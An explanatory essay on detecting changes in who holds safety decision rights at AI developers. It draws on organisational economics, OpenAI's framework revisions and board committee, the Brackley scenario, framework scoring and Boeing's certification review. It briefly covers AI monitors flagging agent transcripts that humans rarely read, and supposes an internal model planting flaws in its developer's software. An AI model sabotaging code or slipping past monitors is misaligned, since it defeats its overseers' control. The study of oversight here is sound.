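# Detecting a change in who holds decision rights over safety inside an AI developer

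## What safety decision rights are, and how they can change hands

A company that develops advanced AI models must decide many times a year whether to begin a training run, let its own staff use a new model, or release that model to the public. A safety decision right is the power to make such a decision on safety grounds, in a way that others in the company must follow. The larger developers, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), describe these powers in a safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards and who decides.

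Safety decision rights can change hands when staff leave, boards turn over or executives reorganise the company, and a group that could once hold up a release may lose that power. But a company may also start to release riskier models because the same people, with the same powers, have come to accept more risk. The two changes look much alike from outside, and insiders are not always better able to tell them apart.

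A veto is a decision right that can only block or delay, and its holder can use it without anyone else's consent. An advisory role carries a right to be heard before the decision but no power to block it. People tend to confuse the two because a widely respected adviser can appear to have a veto until the advice is unwelcome. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) ask who inside an organisation can halt the training or deployment of an AI system, and add: "Not recommend stopping. Not request a delay." Their example of a real veto is a rocket launch, where every station answers in turn and a single "no-go" keeps the rocket on the pad.

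### From evaluation to launch

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, after publicly announcing a delay. Six groups were, or could have been, involved in the release.

The evaluation team tests what a model can do. Its results left OpenAI unable to rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. By August 7, the company was expanding its tests and pausing internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Evaluators mostly report findings, which don't stop anything by themselves, but there are exceptions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch lists "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" among its precautions, where alignment means roughly that the model does what its developers intend. If a model that fails this evaluation really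 does stay out of use, whoever sets the pass mark holds a veto, as long as nobody higher up can waive the result.

The evaluators' results go to an internal advisory group and then to the executives. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the advisers recommend and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The process is somewhat different under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, where the company's experts draft a risk report, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination, and the board is told afterwards. The board must approve beforehand only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. The board's power therefore depends on the release, since it can veto some and is only told about others.

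A committee of the board sits above the executives. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI has a four-person committee, led by Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, that can halt a release. OpenAI says the committee gets its briefings on safety evaluations from company leadership. The full board can reverse the executives' decisions and dismiss the chief executive.

The last group is the people who elect the board. In an ordinary company these are the shareholders. At Anthropic, a majority of the directors are elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Electors cannot delay a launch that is days away, but given time they can replace everyone who has the power to delay one.

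Much is already settled before a release reaches the upper end of this chain. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the release decision the last of potentially hundreds, and they want the earlier ones recorded too, such as which evaluations staff ran and which incidents they classed as minor. Some of the earlier decisions on Astra were to pause work. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused certain training for two weeks after agents in one of its cyber evaluations compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It held back some larger training runs for longer, restarted a big one on August 28, and delayed the release while it strengthened the safeguards.

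Somebody said no more than once, but OpenAI's account uses "we" for every one of these steps, so it doesn't show who. The evaluators may have forced the delay by reporting a result that the framework didn't allow anyone to ignore. The chief executive may have chosen to wait, with or without a recommendation from the advisers. The board committee may have insisted on it. Any of these would have produced the same few weeks of delay, but the power to decide would belong to someone different in each case.

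### The four steps of a decision

Economists met this problem in ordinary companies long ago. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, wanted to explain why organisations survive when the people who run them bear little of the financial result. Part of their answer was to stop treating a decision as a single act. They divided it into four steps:

- *initiation*, the generation of proposals;
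- *ratification*, the choice of which proposals to carry out;
- *implementation*, the execution of what has won approval;
- *monitoring*, the measurement of how the people involved performed, and the rewards that follow.

For a model release, a research or product group initiates the decision by proposing a date and a set of safeguards. Whoever gives the go/no-go answer ratifies the proposal. Engineers implement it when they open access to users. Monitoring here concerns people more than the model. Someone judges afterwards whether the release was a mistake, and that judgment affects someone's pay or promotion.

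Fama and Jensen call initiation and implementation together "decision management", and ratification and monitoring together "decision control". They hypothesise that organisations of this kind keep the two apart, so that no individual has exclusive management and control of the same decision. A board sits at the top of the control side and can hire, fire and pay the senior managers and ratify their most important plans. Shareholders usually keep a vote on who sits on the board but delegate nearly everything else.

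In Fama and Jensen's scheme, safety decision rights belong mostly to decision control. The scheme helps identify which of these rights a group holds. For instance, a group that has lost its hold on ratification but kept a part in monitoring may still write a severe report about a release it could not prevent. The reasoning behind the scheme applies less well to safety. Fama and Jensen wanted to protect the residual claimants, the people entitled to whatever money is left once the company has paid everyone else, but a dangerous model does much of its harm to people who have no claim on the company. Their theory gives good reason to expect a board to restrain a chief executive who wastes shareholders' money, but much less reason to expect restraint over a release that enriches shareholders and endangers strangers. This is presumably why some AI developers have added committees and trusts that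 ordinary companies do without.

They also noticed that it can be hard to interpret cases where one executive seems to dominate a company. They thought that sometimes the appearance is accurate and nobody is exercising control, but they expected that more often the executive is simply good at working with the control system. A chief executive who never loses a vote may control the board, or may have learned to bring it only proposals that it will accept.

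### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide under a charter, policy, contract or law, from real authority, effective control over what happens. Aghion and Tirole argue that differences in information can leave the two with different people. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but will hold back if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things, which leaves the subordinate with real authority.

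Their model has a principal, say a chief executive, who holds the right to choose among several projects, and an agent, say a division head, who studies the projects and recommends one. The principal comes to understand the projects with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*. Each can raise that probability by working harder, at a cost. Their interests overlap in part, and a number α between 0 and 1 measures how far the agent's favourite project also serves the principal. Then:

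- If the principal understands the projects, she picks the one she prefers, whatever the agent recommends.
- If she does not and the agent does, she accepts his recommendation. Some of the projects would be very bad for her and she cannot tell which, while his favourite at least has a fair chance of suiting her.
- If neither understands them, nothing goes ahead.

The principal's expected payoff is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*), where *B* is the value to her of her own preferred option and *g*(*E*) is the cost of learning. The middle term covers the case where she rubber-stamps the agent's choice. This happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, and the agent then makes the decision even though he has no formal right to.

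An example with invented numbers shows why counting overrulings reveals little about who really decides. Suppose a chief executive masters the evidence on one release in ten and the division head masters it on nine in ten. The division head makes the real decision when he has mastered the evidence and the chief executive has not, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the time. The chief executive overrules him only when both have mastered the evidence and they disagree. If they would disagree on a fifth of releases, that happens 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 1.8 percent of the time. Now suppose another chief executive masters the evidence on nine releases in ten, as her division head does, and they would disagree on only one in fifty. She overrules him 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.02, or about 1.6 percent of the time. She is firmly in charge, yet she overrules her division head about as often as the first chief executive,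 who has in effect given the decision away.

Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority to subordinates while formal authority stays with the superior. One is overload, because a superior with too many matters to decide learns little about each. Another is urgency, as when company directors wait for the annual report before asking questions and then usually have to accept it for lack of time. A board committee that first hears of a model's test results in a briefing shortly before launch is in much the same position.

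Authority also affects information, because in the model an agent whom nobody can overrule has more reason to gather it. If that is right, evaluators who lose a veto may gradually learn less about the AI models they test, because their findings have less influence on decisions. Their advice would then deserve less weight than before.

AI developers' own use of AI agents is a newer source of rubber-stamping. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, find that senior people and committees still make consequential go/no-go decisions, while AI agents do a growing share of the underlying work and review. Anthropic reports that AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week and that people read about 50 of them. Those transcripts are only part of what a decision-maker would want to know before a release, but in the model's terms, formal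 authority has stayed where it was and *E* has probably fallen. Pistillo and colleagues suggest measuring the loss by mixing deliberately flawed proposals in with the real ones and counting how many the human signatories override.

The model assumes a single informed agent, who wants his project to go ahead. An AI developer has at least two informed parties: the evaluators, who know what the AI system can do, and the research division, which built the system and knows what a delay would cost. A chief executive who cannot judge the evidence herself must choose whose summary to trust. If she starts relying on the research division's summary instead of the evaluators', real authority can pass to the research division without any change to written policy.

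### Five explanations for one release

At Brackley, an invented developer, a five-member safety panel can veto public releases. The written standard requires safeguards against serious misuse to be "adequate". Last year testers got past the safeguards on a model, B4, in 8% of attempts, and the panel held the release for six weeks until engineers had improved the safeguards. This year testers got past B5's safeguards at the same rate, with equally serious attacks, but B5 was released on schedule.

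It may have been a *transfer of control*, a change in who can block a decision, with the evidence and the written standard unchanged. In January the chief executive gave the head of research the final say over releases. The panel still meets, and it objected to B5 just as it had to B4, but the head of research released the model after hearing the objection.

Or it may have been *priority drift*, a gradual change in what the same decision-makers are willing to accept. The same five people sit on the panel and still hold the veto. Since B4, they have seen competitors release models with weaker safeguards without disaster, and 8 in 100 no longer alarms them. They voted yes on B5, though a no vote would still have delayed it.

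A third explanation is *scope loss*, in which a decision right stays the same but the important decisions move outside what it covers. Brackley offered B5 as a "preview" to forty thousand business customers. The panel can veto public releases, but the policy does not count a preview as one, so Brackley could go ahead without consulting or overruling the panel.

Scope loss can be undramatic. In the framework revision that Fortune (2025) reported in April, OpenAI moved the risks of persuasion, meaning a model's power to change people's minds, into its other policies. This narrowed the range of questions before the advisory group without requiring any cut to its powers. Internal use raises the same issue on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, covers models that the company has deployed externally and, only "in some cases", those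 it uses internally. A right that applies to public release matters less as a company does more of its important work with unreleased models.

Brackley might also have *split* the panel's decision right among several holders. Suppose it dissolved the panel and gave the veto jointly to the heads of security, policy and product, so that a release stopped only if all three objected. The head of security objected to B5, but the other two did not, and it shipped. This fits Aghion and Tirole's prediction that intervention gets harder when several superiors share the right to intervene and must agree unanimously. But the effect depends on the voting rule. If one objection were enough, the same split would have made B5 harder to release than B4.

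The last kind of change is *bypass*, where the right still exists and clearly covers the decision, but people act without going to its holder. The product group opened access to B5 on a Friday, before the test results had reached the panel, and the panel's members read about the launch over the weekend. Unlike scope loss, bypass breaks a rule. A single bypass may be just a mistake. But if nobody is held accountable and it happens again with B6, the people who can switch a model on have gained real authority over releases, regardless of the policy.

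### Whose "no" would stop it now?

All five stories end with Brackley releasing the same model to the same users, so someone who knows only that the model is riskier than one it would have released last year cannot tell which story is true. A cautious outcome is no more informative. Astra's delay is good evidence that OpenAI was willing to wait, but poor evidence about who could have made it wait. One kind of change can also lead to another. A panel that has lost two arguments with the head of research may begin to approve what it would once have opposed, in which case transfer has caused drift.

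What separates the stories is a question about a case that did not occur. *With the same evidence and the same written standard, whose "no" would now stop the decision?*

Both conditions are needed because a release can come earlier without a shift in power. If Brackley's engineers had cut the failure rate from 8 in 100 to 1 in 100, that improvement could have explained the earlier release. If Brackley had rewritten its standard to permit a rate of 8 in 100, the panel could have approved B5 with no change in its veto or its caution. The right to rewrite the standard is also a decision right, and the same question applies to it. At Anthropic, for example, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy and the board approves them.

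The question is about power and leaves inclination aside. A panel that no longer wants to object may still be able to.

| What happened at Brackley | Whose "no" would stop B5 now? |
|---|---|
| Transfer of control | The head of research's; the panel's no longer would |
| Priority drift | The panel's, as before |
| Scope loss | The panel's for a public release, the product group's for a preview |
| Splitting | The three department heads', if all of them object |
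| Bypass | The panel's on paper; in practice, that of whoever can open access |

The panel keeps its power over B5 only under priority drift. Scope loss, splitting and bypass all take that power away, but without the plain handover from one holder to another that marks a transfer. One would look for evidence of scope loss in the definition of a "release", of splitting in a voting rule, and of bypass in the dates when people received the test results.

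Nobody can run B5 again with the panel voting the other way, so we have to use indirect evidence to work out who decides. There are four views on how to interpret that evidence. The first relies on written powers, because a charter, policy, contract or law obliges everyone else to obey. The second looks at appointments and reporting lines, because a veto gives its holder little power if they owe their job to the person who wants the release. The third is stricter and accepts only a stop that someone has used or tested, because an untried power may not work in practice. The fourth holds that talk of a transfer is often mistaken, because the same people still decide and only their idea of acceptable risk has changed.

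## The view that written powers show who decides

The most direct way to find out who can stop a release is to read the documents that grant that power. Charters, safety frameworks and agreements with regulators name the people who approve, advise and overrule. On this view, control moves when someone rewrites those documents, so anyone who suspects a transfer should first compare the old and new versions.

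This view has a good deal going for it, because documents bind people who have since changed their minds. If a charter allows a committee to delay a release, an executive who goes ahead despite the delay has broken a rule, and the committee can complain to the board, a regulator and perhaps a court. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

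Documents are also dated, so one can check whether a rule changed before or after a disputed release. Comparing versions doesn't depend on anyone's memory or goodwill. Two people who read the same two versions will find the same deleted sentence, but they could argue at length about whether a chief executive has become less cautious.

Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority partly supports this view, though it might seem to count against it. When a superior and a subordinate openly disagree, whoever holds the formal right wins, and open disagreement is the case that matters when we ask whose "no" would stop a decision.

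### How to compare two versions

For each version of each document, the comparison needs six entries.

- *The verb.* "Approve", "veto" and "delay" mark a decision right, "recommend" and "be consulted" an advisory role. "Oversee" is the awkward one, since it can mean anything from reversing a decision to reading about it, so one has to look for what the overseer may do on finding a problem.
- *Appointment and removal.* Who chooses the holder of the power, for how long, and who can end the term early?
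- *Override.* Who can set the decision aside, and do they need anyone's agreement?
- *Amendment.* Who can change the text? A panel whose veto the chief executive can delete on a Friday afternoon has a much weaker veto than one whose powers sit in a charter.
- *Notice.* Who must hear about the decision, how soon, and do they have to ask? A board can't reverse a release it hasn't heard of.
- *Coverage.* Which decisions does the power reach? The answer is often in a definition or a footnote.

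Entries in a record of decision rights should draw on all the documents in force on the same day, because the power to decide and the power to choose who decides are often set out in different documents. Anthropic's safety framework, for instance, does not explain how the company's share classes and trust determine who elects the board. Changes to the safety standard should be recorded on a separate line, since they can allow more models to pass without changing who decides.

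### The Preparedness Framework in 2023 and 2025

OpenAI is a good test case because it has published more than one version of its main safety document. It published the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023. Under this framework, staff rated a model's risk in several categories as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if every rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if none of those ratings was critical.

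A Preparedness team ran the tests and reported monthly to a Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board. The advisory group, drawn from across the company, assessed each case, and its chair sent the case to the leadership with suggested next steps. As in the later version, "leadership" meant the chief executive or a delegate, who made the final decision, though the board could reverse it. The framework explicitly allowed the leadership to decide without the advisory group, so the group could not "filibuster".

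In one of the framework's two worked examples, testers discover a better way of prompting and forecast that a model will reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months, once its training finishes. The rule against further development takes effect only after the advisory group accepts the evidence and the chief executive agrees. The limit therefore depends on the chief executive's judgment, although it looks automatic. If the chief executive had rejected the forecast, the advisers could have done nothing more, and the board would have had to step in.

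OpenAI replaced this version in April 2025. The entries compare as follows.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory group's verb | Assess and recommend | Recommend; also approve threat models and settle whether a doubtful case is covered |
| Final decision | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive or delegate, expressly including the acceptance of remaining risk |
| Who appoints the advisers | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
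| Override | Board | Board |
| Amendment | Leadership, on the advisers' recommendation; board can reverse | The same |
| Notice | Board gets documents without asking, and a monthly report | Board committee has "visibility" and can require reports |
| Coverage | Outside release, and further development of the riskiest models | The same, plus some internal use |

No veto changed hands. The chief executive still made the decision, and the board could still reverse it. But three smaller things changed.

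The board lost its role in choosing advisers and the promise that it would receive documents without asking. Neither gave it the power to block anything, and OpenAI may well have kept consulting the board out of habit. But the right to reverse a decision depends on hearing about it in time, and the new text leaves more of that to the committee's initiative.

The advisory group gained a little power. It now approves threat models, the accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm, and makes the final decision on whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework. That second power could matter a lot if someone wants to treat a new model as a minor update. But the group's members still serve one-year terms at the leadership's discretion, so the chief executive can remove an awkward adviser by not renewing the appointment.

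The third change is a looser standard. The old rule required a model to rate medium or lower after safeguards. The 2025 version instead requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it lists accepting the remaining risk among the leadership's responsibilities. This gives more discretion to the chief executive, who applies the standard. The difference is probably smaller than it looks, though, because the chief executive also had the final say on the ratings under the old rule.

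OpenAI attached a list of twelve changes to the new version. The list covers the new risk categories and the lower priority of safety drills, and has an item on clarifying governance. It does not mention that the board lost its consultation role or that the documents no longer arrive automatically. Anyone relying on the company's summary would have missed both changes, which is a good reason to compare the full texts.

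### The Safety and Security Committee

The larger changes in the board's role happened outside the Preparedness Framework. In May 2024 the board formed a Safety and Security Committee. According to OpenAI (2024), the committee would make recommendations to the full board, beginning with a 90-day review of the company's safety processes. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the four directors who led it. Five senior employees also sat on it, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness and security. Forming the committee transferred no formal power, because it could only recommend and the full board could already reverse decisions under the framework. If the committee had held a veto, Altman would have been helping to review his own decisions.

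The review led to a different committee in September 2024. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes it as an independent board committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, with three other directors as members. Neither Altman nor the employees are on it. The committee, "along with the full board", oversees launches and has the authority to delay a release until the company has dealt with any safety concerns.

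The written powers did change this time, but how much depends on those five quoted words. If they mean that either body can delay a release by itself, then four directors gained a veto that had previously required the whole board. If the committee and the board must act together, the committee gained almost nothing, since the board could already undo a decision to release. The first reading seems more likely to matter in practice, because there would be little point in removing the chief executive from a committee that could do nothing without the full board. But the wording comes only from a website announcement, and a real dispute would depend on the committee's formal mandate.

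The later documents don't quite match this one. In its February 2025 report on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described the advisory group as making recommendations and the committee as overseeing major releases. Two months later, the new Preparedness Framework gave the committee the right to review decisions and demand reports, but gave the power to reverse decisions to "the Board" and left out the committee's authority to delay. Under the September announcement, the committee was also to approve a new, integrated safety framework, but the leadership has the final say on changes to the Preparedness Framework. None of this amounts to a repeal, but someone who read only the framework would list the committee as a reviewer, whereas from the announcement alone they would list it as the holder of a veto.

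In October 2025 OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, reported that the attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements that allowed the restructuring. Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, though he can attend all the company's board meetings and see the information that board receives about safety decisions.

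Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirm powers the committee already had. If so, they did little to expand those powers but made them harder to weaken. Before the restructuring, OpenAI could have weakened the committee by its own decision, whereas afterwards it would presumably have had to break a commitment to two state attorneys general.

Kolter also described the committee as able to "request delays" of releases, which Rosenbacke and colleagues would not count as a power to say no. Kolter was probably speaking loosely, and O'Brien describes the committee as able to halt a release. But whether it can halt a release or only request a delay has to be determined from the wording of the agreements, not from an interview about them.

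A comparison can also go wrong by following only one document. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 and stated that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. Yet the new document covers "harmful manipulation", which is close to the persuasion risk that OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier. A reader who tracked only the Preparedness Framework would not see that the topic had partly returned.

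The most recent change is to the committee's membership. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the committee, and would be a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and has worked on evaluating advanced models for the US government. The announcement describes a stronger committee but gives it no new power. His appointment therefore changes none of the six entries, even though a committee with one more expert in AI alignment may well be readier to object.

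These documents show only one plausible transfer of a veto between 2023 and 2026, from the chief executive to the board in September 2024. Safety may still have lost ground at OpenAI in those years, but the evidence would have to come from how people used these powers or from decisions the powers never covered.

### Models that stay inside the company

A footnote in the 2023 Preparedness Framework limits the word "deployment" to ways of releasing a technology "for external impact". If a model still rated high after safeguards, OpenAI could not offer it to customers but could keep developing it. The framework required strong security against theft, but its limit on deployment did not stop OpenAI's own staff from using the model at work.

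Suppose engineers at Brackley, the invented developer, start using a new model, B6, in March to write the code for its successor, and the company plans to sell B6 in August. The safety panel vetoes the August release, and Brackley obeys. The veto prevents customers from misusing B6, but it comes five months after B6 gained the chance to plant flaws in Brackley's own software, and the successor already exists. This is scope loss, and it can happen without any change to the written policy.

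OpenAI narrowed the gap in April 2025 with a newer framework that covers AI agents used only inside the company, if they substantially advance what such systems can do. A model that reaches the high level in cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. A model that reaches the critical level in any category needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

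The coverage is still uneven. At the high level in biology, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before external deployment, but at the high level in AI self-improvement it lists only security controls. It defines the self-improvement level as an effect equal to giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and that effect occurs almost entirely inside the company. OpenAI treats this level as an early warning, the point by which it should have made large investments in safety and security before something more dangerous arrives. That is a reasonable use for a threshold, but it doesn't create a decision that anyone has the power to block.

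The same problem affects the board. Its committee can delay "a release", but internal use isn't a release. The board can reverse decisions made under the framework, but it has nothing to reverse when internal use requires no such decision. The OpenAI Foundation says the committee governs safety practices "across all of OpenAI", which describes the breadth of its oversight but not its powers. In an emergency the board could always instruct or dismiss the chief executive, but directors will be slower to do that than to delay a launch for three weeks, because it is far more drastic.

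Comparing texts will not reveal this kind of scope loss, because the coverage entry stays the same while the company's work changes. An observer also needs to know when staff began using each model and when the first decision that someone could veto took place. If the interval between them grows from one model to the next, the veto is losing importance. OpenAI listed a blocking evaluation before internal use among its precautions for GPT-6 Astra, which would eliminate that interval if it works as described. But a company can drop a precaution adopted for one launch more easily than a rule in its framework.

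### Scoring many frameworks at once

Close reading of one company takes a long time and doesn't show whether the company is unusual. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, instead scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, in a study published in December 2025 and since revised. Governance makes up a quarter of the total score, and decision-making makes up a quarter of governance, or about 6% of the total.

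The decision-making score is the average of four criteria with equal weight. Does each major risk have a named owner? Does a management committee for risk meet regularly? Has the company defined how it makes go/no-go decisions? Has it defined what happens after an incident? The researchers gave each criterion a percentage for how fully the framework addresses it. These are the revised scores for seven of the twelve:

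| Company | Risk owners | Risk committee | Go/no-go decisions | Incidents | Decision-making |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 0% | 90% | 75% | 50% | 54% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 0% | 75% | 50% | 44% |
| NVIDIA | 50% | 0% | 50% | 75% | 44% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 0% | 75% | 0% | 38% |
| OpenAI | 10% | 0% | 75% | 25% | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 13% |
| Cohere | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 5% |

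G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scores highest, and the researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Anthropic's score is for a May 2025 version that the company has since replaced. OpenAI scores 28% despite having both an advisory group and a board committee, because those are scored under other headings, where each gets 90%.

These scores measure how clearly a company has written down its procedures, not who has the power. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, get 75% for go/no-go decisions, although different people make the decision in each. If OpenAI moved the final say from its chief executive to its head of research and described the new arrangement just as clearly, control would plainly have been transferred, but the score should not change. None of the four criteria concerns who appoints the decision-maker or who can overrule the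 decision.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge other limits. A company may do more or less than it publishes. The criteria give credit for having a process, even a bad one. Choosing between a score of 25% and 50% requires judgment.

Their comparison of successive versions is more useful for detecting a transfer. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils with a role in governance, whereas Version 3.0 refers to an "appropriate governance function". The same councils may still be doing the same work. But if Google later moved that work to a product division, the published text would still be accurate, and outsiders comparing versions would find no change. xAI made a similar change to its commitments when it replaced "would" with "may" in several places.

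### Rules that exist for show

This view assumes that people inside the company follow the text. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave a general reason to doubt that in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders regard them as proper. A hospital or school with the expected committees and procedures gets money and approval more easily, whether or not the procedures help anyone do the work. When the procedures get in the way, the organisation tends to keep them but work around them, which Meyer and Rowan called *decoupling*. Decoupling lasts because managers avoid inspecting too closely and people trust one another to do their jobs.

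AI safety frameworks are obvious candidates for decoupling, in which an organization's formal policy has little effect on what it does. At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish these frameworks, and the governments present wanted to see them. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve frameworks score zero on internal audit, and that most use discretionary wording about pausing development. Decoupling would produce both results, but so would a young industry that hasn't yet worked out its procedures.

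The objection also applies to OpenAI's committee. A company facing public criticism over safety would have good reason to set up a committee that looks independent, even if it expected the committee never to stop anything. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the AI policy nonprofit Encode, told O'Brien that the October 2025 commitments could be a very big deal or "just be the words on paper", and that nobody yet knew which.

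Defenders of written powers can reasonably reply that without a written rule, nobody could recognise a bypass. In July 2025 xAI released its model Grok 4 without the customary report on the model's capabilities and risks. Stelling and colleagues can cite this as a failure to follow through because xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results. If xAI had promised nothing, the launch would only have been poorly documented. Likewise, Brackley's panel members have grounds for complaint when they learn of a launch from the weekend news, because the policy entitled them to see the test results beforehand.

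The reply works only for rules that someone could break. If the commitment is that a company "may consider" a pause, nothing the company does would violate it. Someone also has to notice a violation and be free to talk about it. The reply is also weaker than the original claim, because it treats the text as a standard for judging conduct. We then need evidence of the conduct to learn who really decides.

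Meyer and Rowan's argument suggests that deletions from the text should count for more than additions, particularly when the company doesn't draw attention to them. If outsiders reward a company for having safety bodies, it has a motive to add them that is unrelated to any shift in power. It has much less to gain, in appearances, from removing a safeguard. By that reasoning, the board's loss of its right to be consulted on OpenAI's safety advisers deserves a closer look than such a small right would normally get. The deletion may have been only tidying up. It may also have brought the text into line with what the company was already doing, in which case the board had stopped mattering to those appointments some time before the date on the new version.

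## The view that appointments and reporting lines show who decides

In 2025, OpenAI's board lost the right to a say in who advises the company on safety. On a second view, rights of this kind reveal more about control than the wording of any veto. If the head of research can dismiss the head of safety, outrank her at the launch meeting, or leave her team short of staff and computing power, she cannot veto his releases in practice, even if company policy gives her that right.

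Suppose Brackley gives its head of safety the sole power to block a release but lets the chief executive replace her at will. She blocks B6, so he dismisses her, appoints someone more agreeable, and releases B6 three weeks later. Her veto only delayed the release until he could replace her. Such dismissals would be rare, because she can foresee them. She may save her objections for the one case worth losing her job over and settle for small improvements in the rest. Brackley would then have an unused veto and a head of safety who nearly always agreed with the chief executive, and a visitor might mistake this for a healthy working relationship.

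Fama and Jensen's scheme supports this view. It places rewarding people on the control side of a decision, along with ratification. A head of research who sets the pay of the person ratifying his releases therefore takes part in both sides of the decision. Dismissing a head of safety makes news and may drive out other staff. A smaller bonus or a refused request for two more engineers does neither, but the head of safety will still understand the message.

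### Boeing's certification staff

Aircraft certification is a close parallel because the people who do the checking have legal authority but are paid by the company they check. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, relies on more than 1,000 Boeing employees to approve designs, witness tests and inspect parts on its behalf. Congress ordered a review in 2020, and an expert panel published its findings in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. The panel drew on more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, seven surveys and over 250 interviews.

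Boeing had already reorganised these employees to shield them from pressure. The panel thought the change had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but that some remained, particularly through salaries and the ranking of staff for furloughs. The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). The panel didn't count how often managers retaliated, so its findings are better evidence of how a protected position can fail than of how often it does.

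### What each sign shows

A natural starting point is who appoints and removes the head of safety, since that person limits how far she can go. In most companies the chief executive has always held this power, so his holding it is not evidence of a change. It is evidence if the power moves, for example from the board to the chief executive, or if a removal closely follows an objection. It also matters who appoints the person holding this power. At Anthropic, this means looking past the chief executive to the trustees who elect most of the directors.

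A reporting line shows whose instructions the head of safety is supposed to follow, but it can change before or after control actually shifts. Boeing changed its organisation chart to give its certifying engineers more independence, yet the FAA panel found that some of them had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Boeing's written procedures still described the old structure too. A chart can also change late, as when a new line from safety into research only records that research has already been giving the instructions for a year.

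Whoever sets pay can reward agreement without saying so. At Boeing, an engineer's company supervisor controlled pay and career path and also took part in the annual audit of the engineer's work for the regulator. Some certifying staff told the panel that their managers had begun to treat them differently or had given them new assignments they hadn't asked for. These accounts are usually read as signs of weakness, but they also suggest some strength, because an engineer punished for an unwelcome ruling must have made one.

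Executive pay can also make a company look more careful about safety than it is. Boeing's board included product safety in the formula for executives' annual bonuses, but the panel calculated that safety made up only about 4% of the 2022 award. An incentive that small is unlikely to change many executives' decisions about delivery dates.

Control of the computing budget matters more at an AI developer than at most companies, because safety staff need computing power to test models and run experiments. Whoever allocates it influences how much they can find out. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a cut makes evaluators less likely to understand a model well enough for anyone to defer to them. But every research team wants more computing power than it has, so a refusal is informative only when compared with the answers other teams received. A safety team could also lose its veto without any cut to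 its budget.

When a post is vacant, someone else makes its decisions, and an acting head who wants the permanent job has a reason to please whoever will make the appointment. But a post can also stay vacant because specialists are scarce and searches are slow. Interviewees told the FAA panel that experienced certification staff were leaving Boeing without being replaced, and the panel heard of a similar problem at the FAA. Since both organizations were affected, a shortage of qualified people is a likelier explanation than a plan to weaken one of them.

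The successor's background is probably the weakest sign on the list. Appointing someone from the product side may suggest that the chief executive wanted fewer objections, but a product executive whom the chief executive trusts might win arguments that a safety researcher would lose. A successor from the safety team may be the member who objected least. How the successor handles the first case the predecessor would have opposed is more informative than their background.

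Attendance at the launch meeting shows who has a chance to object before the decision. Boeing's pilots had no seat at some of the company's highest-level decision meetings, and some interviewees thought that whether executives listened to pilots depended on who the executives were. On that account, the pilots' role was advisory and depended on executives' goodwill. But people who attend may have no vote, and the decision may be made elsewhere. FAA staff described cases in which Boeing reached agreements with FAA managers that overruled the certifying staff and the FAA's own oversight team without consulting them, so attending the official meeting would have made no difference.

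People can also lose authority without anyone intending to take it from them. Boeing's specialists in human factors, the study of how pilots and crews interact with an aircraft, once set the standard for the industry. The panel attributed their loss of influence to a series of administrative decisions, including reorganisation, downsizing and moving the company's headquarters. Each decision could have had a legitimate purpose unrelated to safety.

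### Risk officers in American banks

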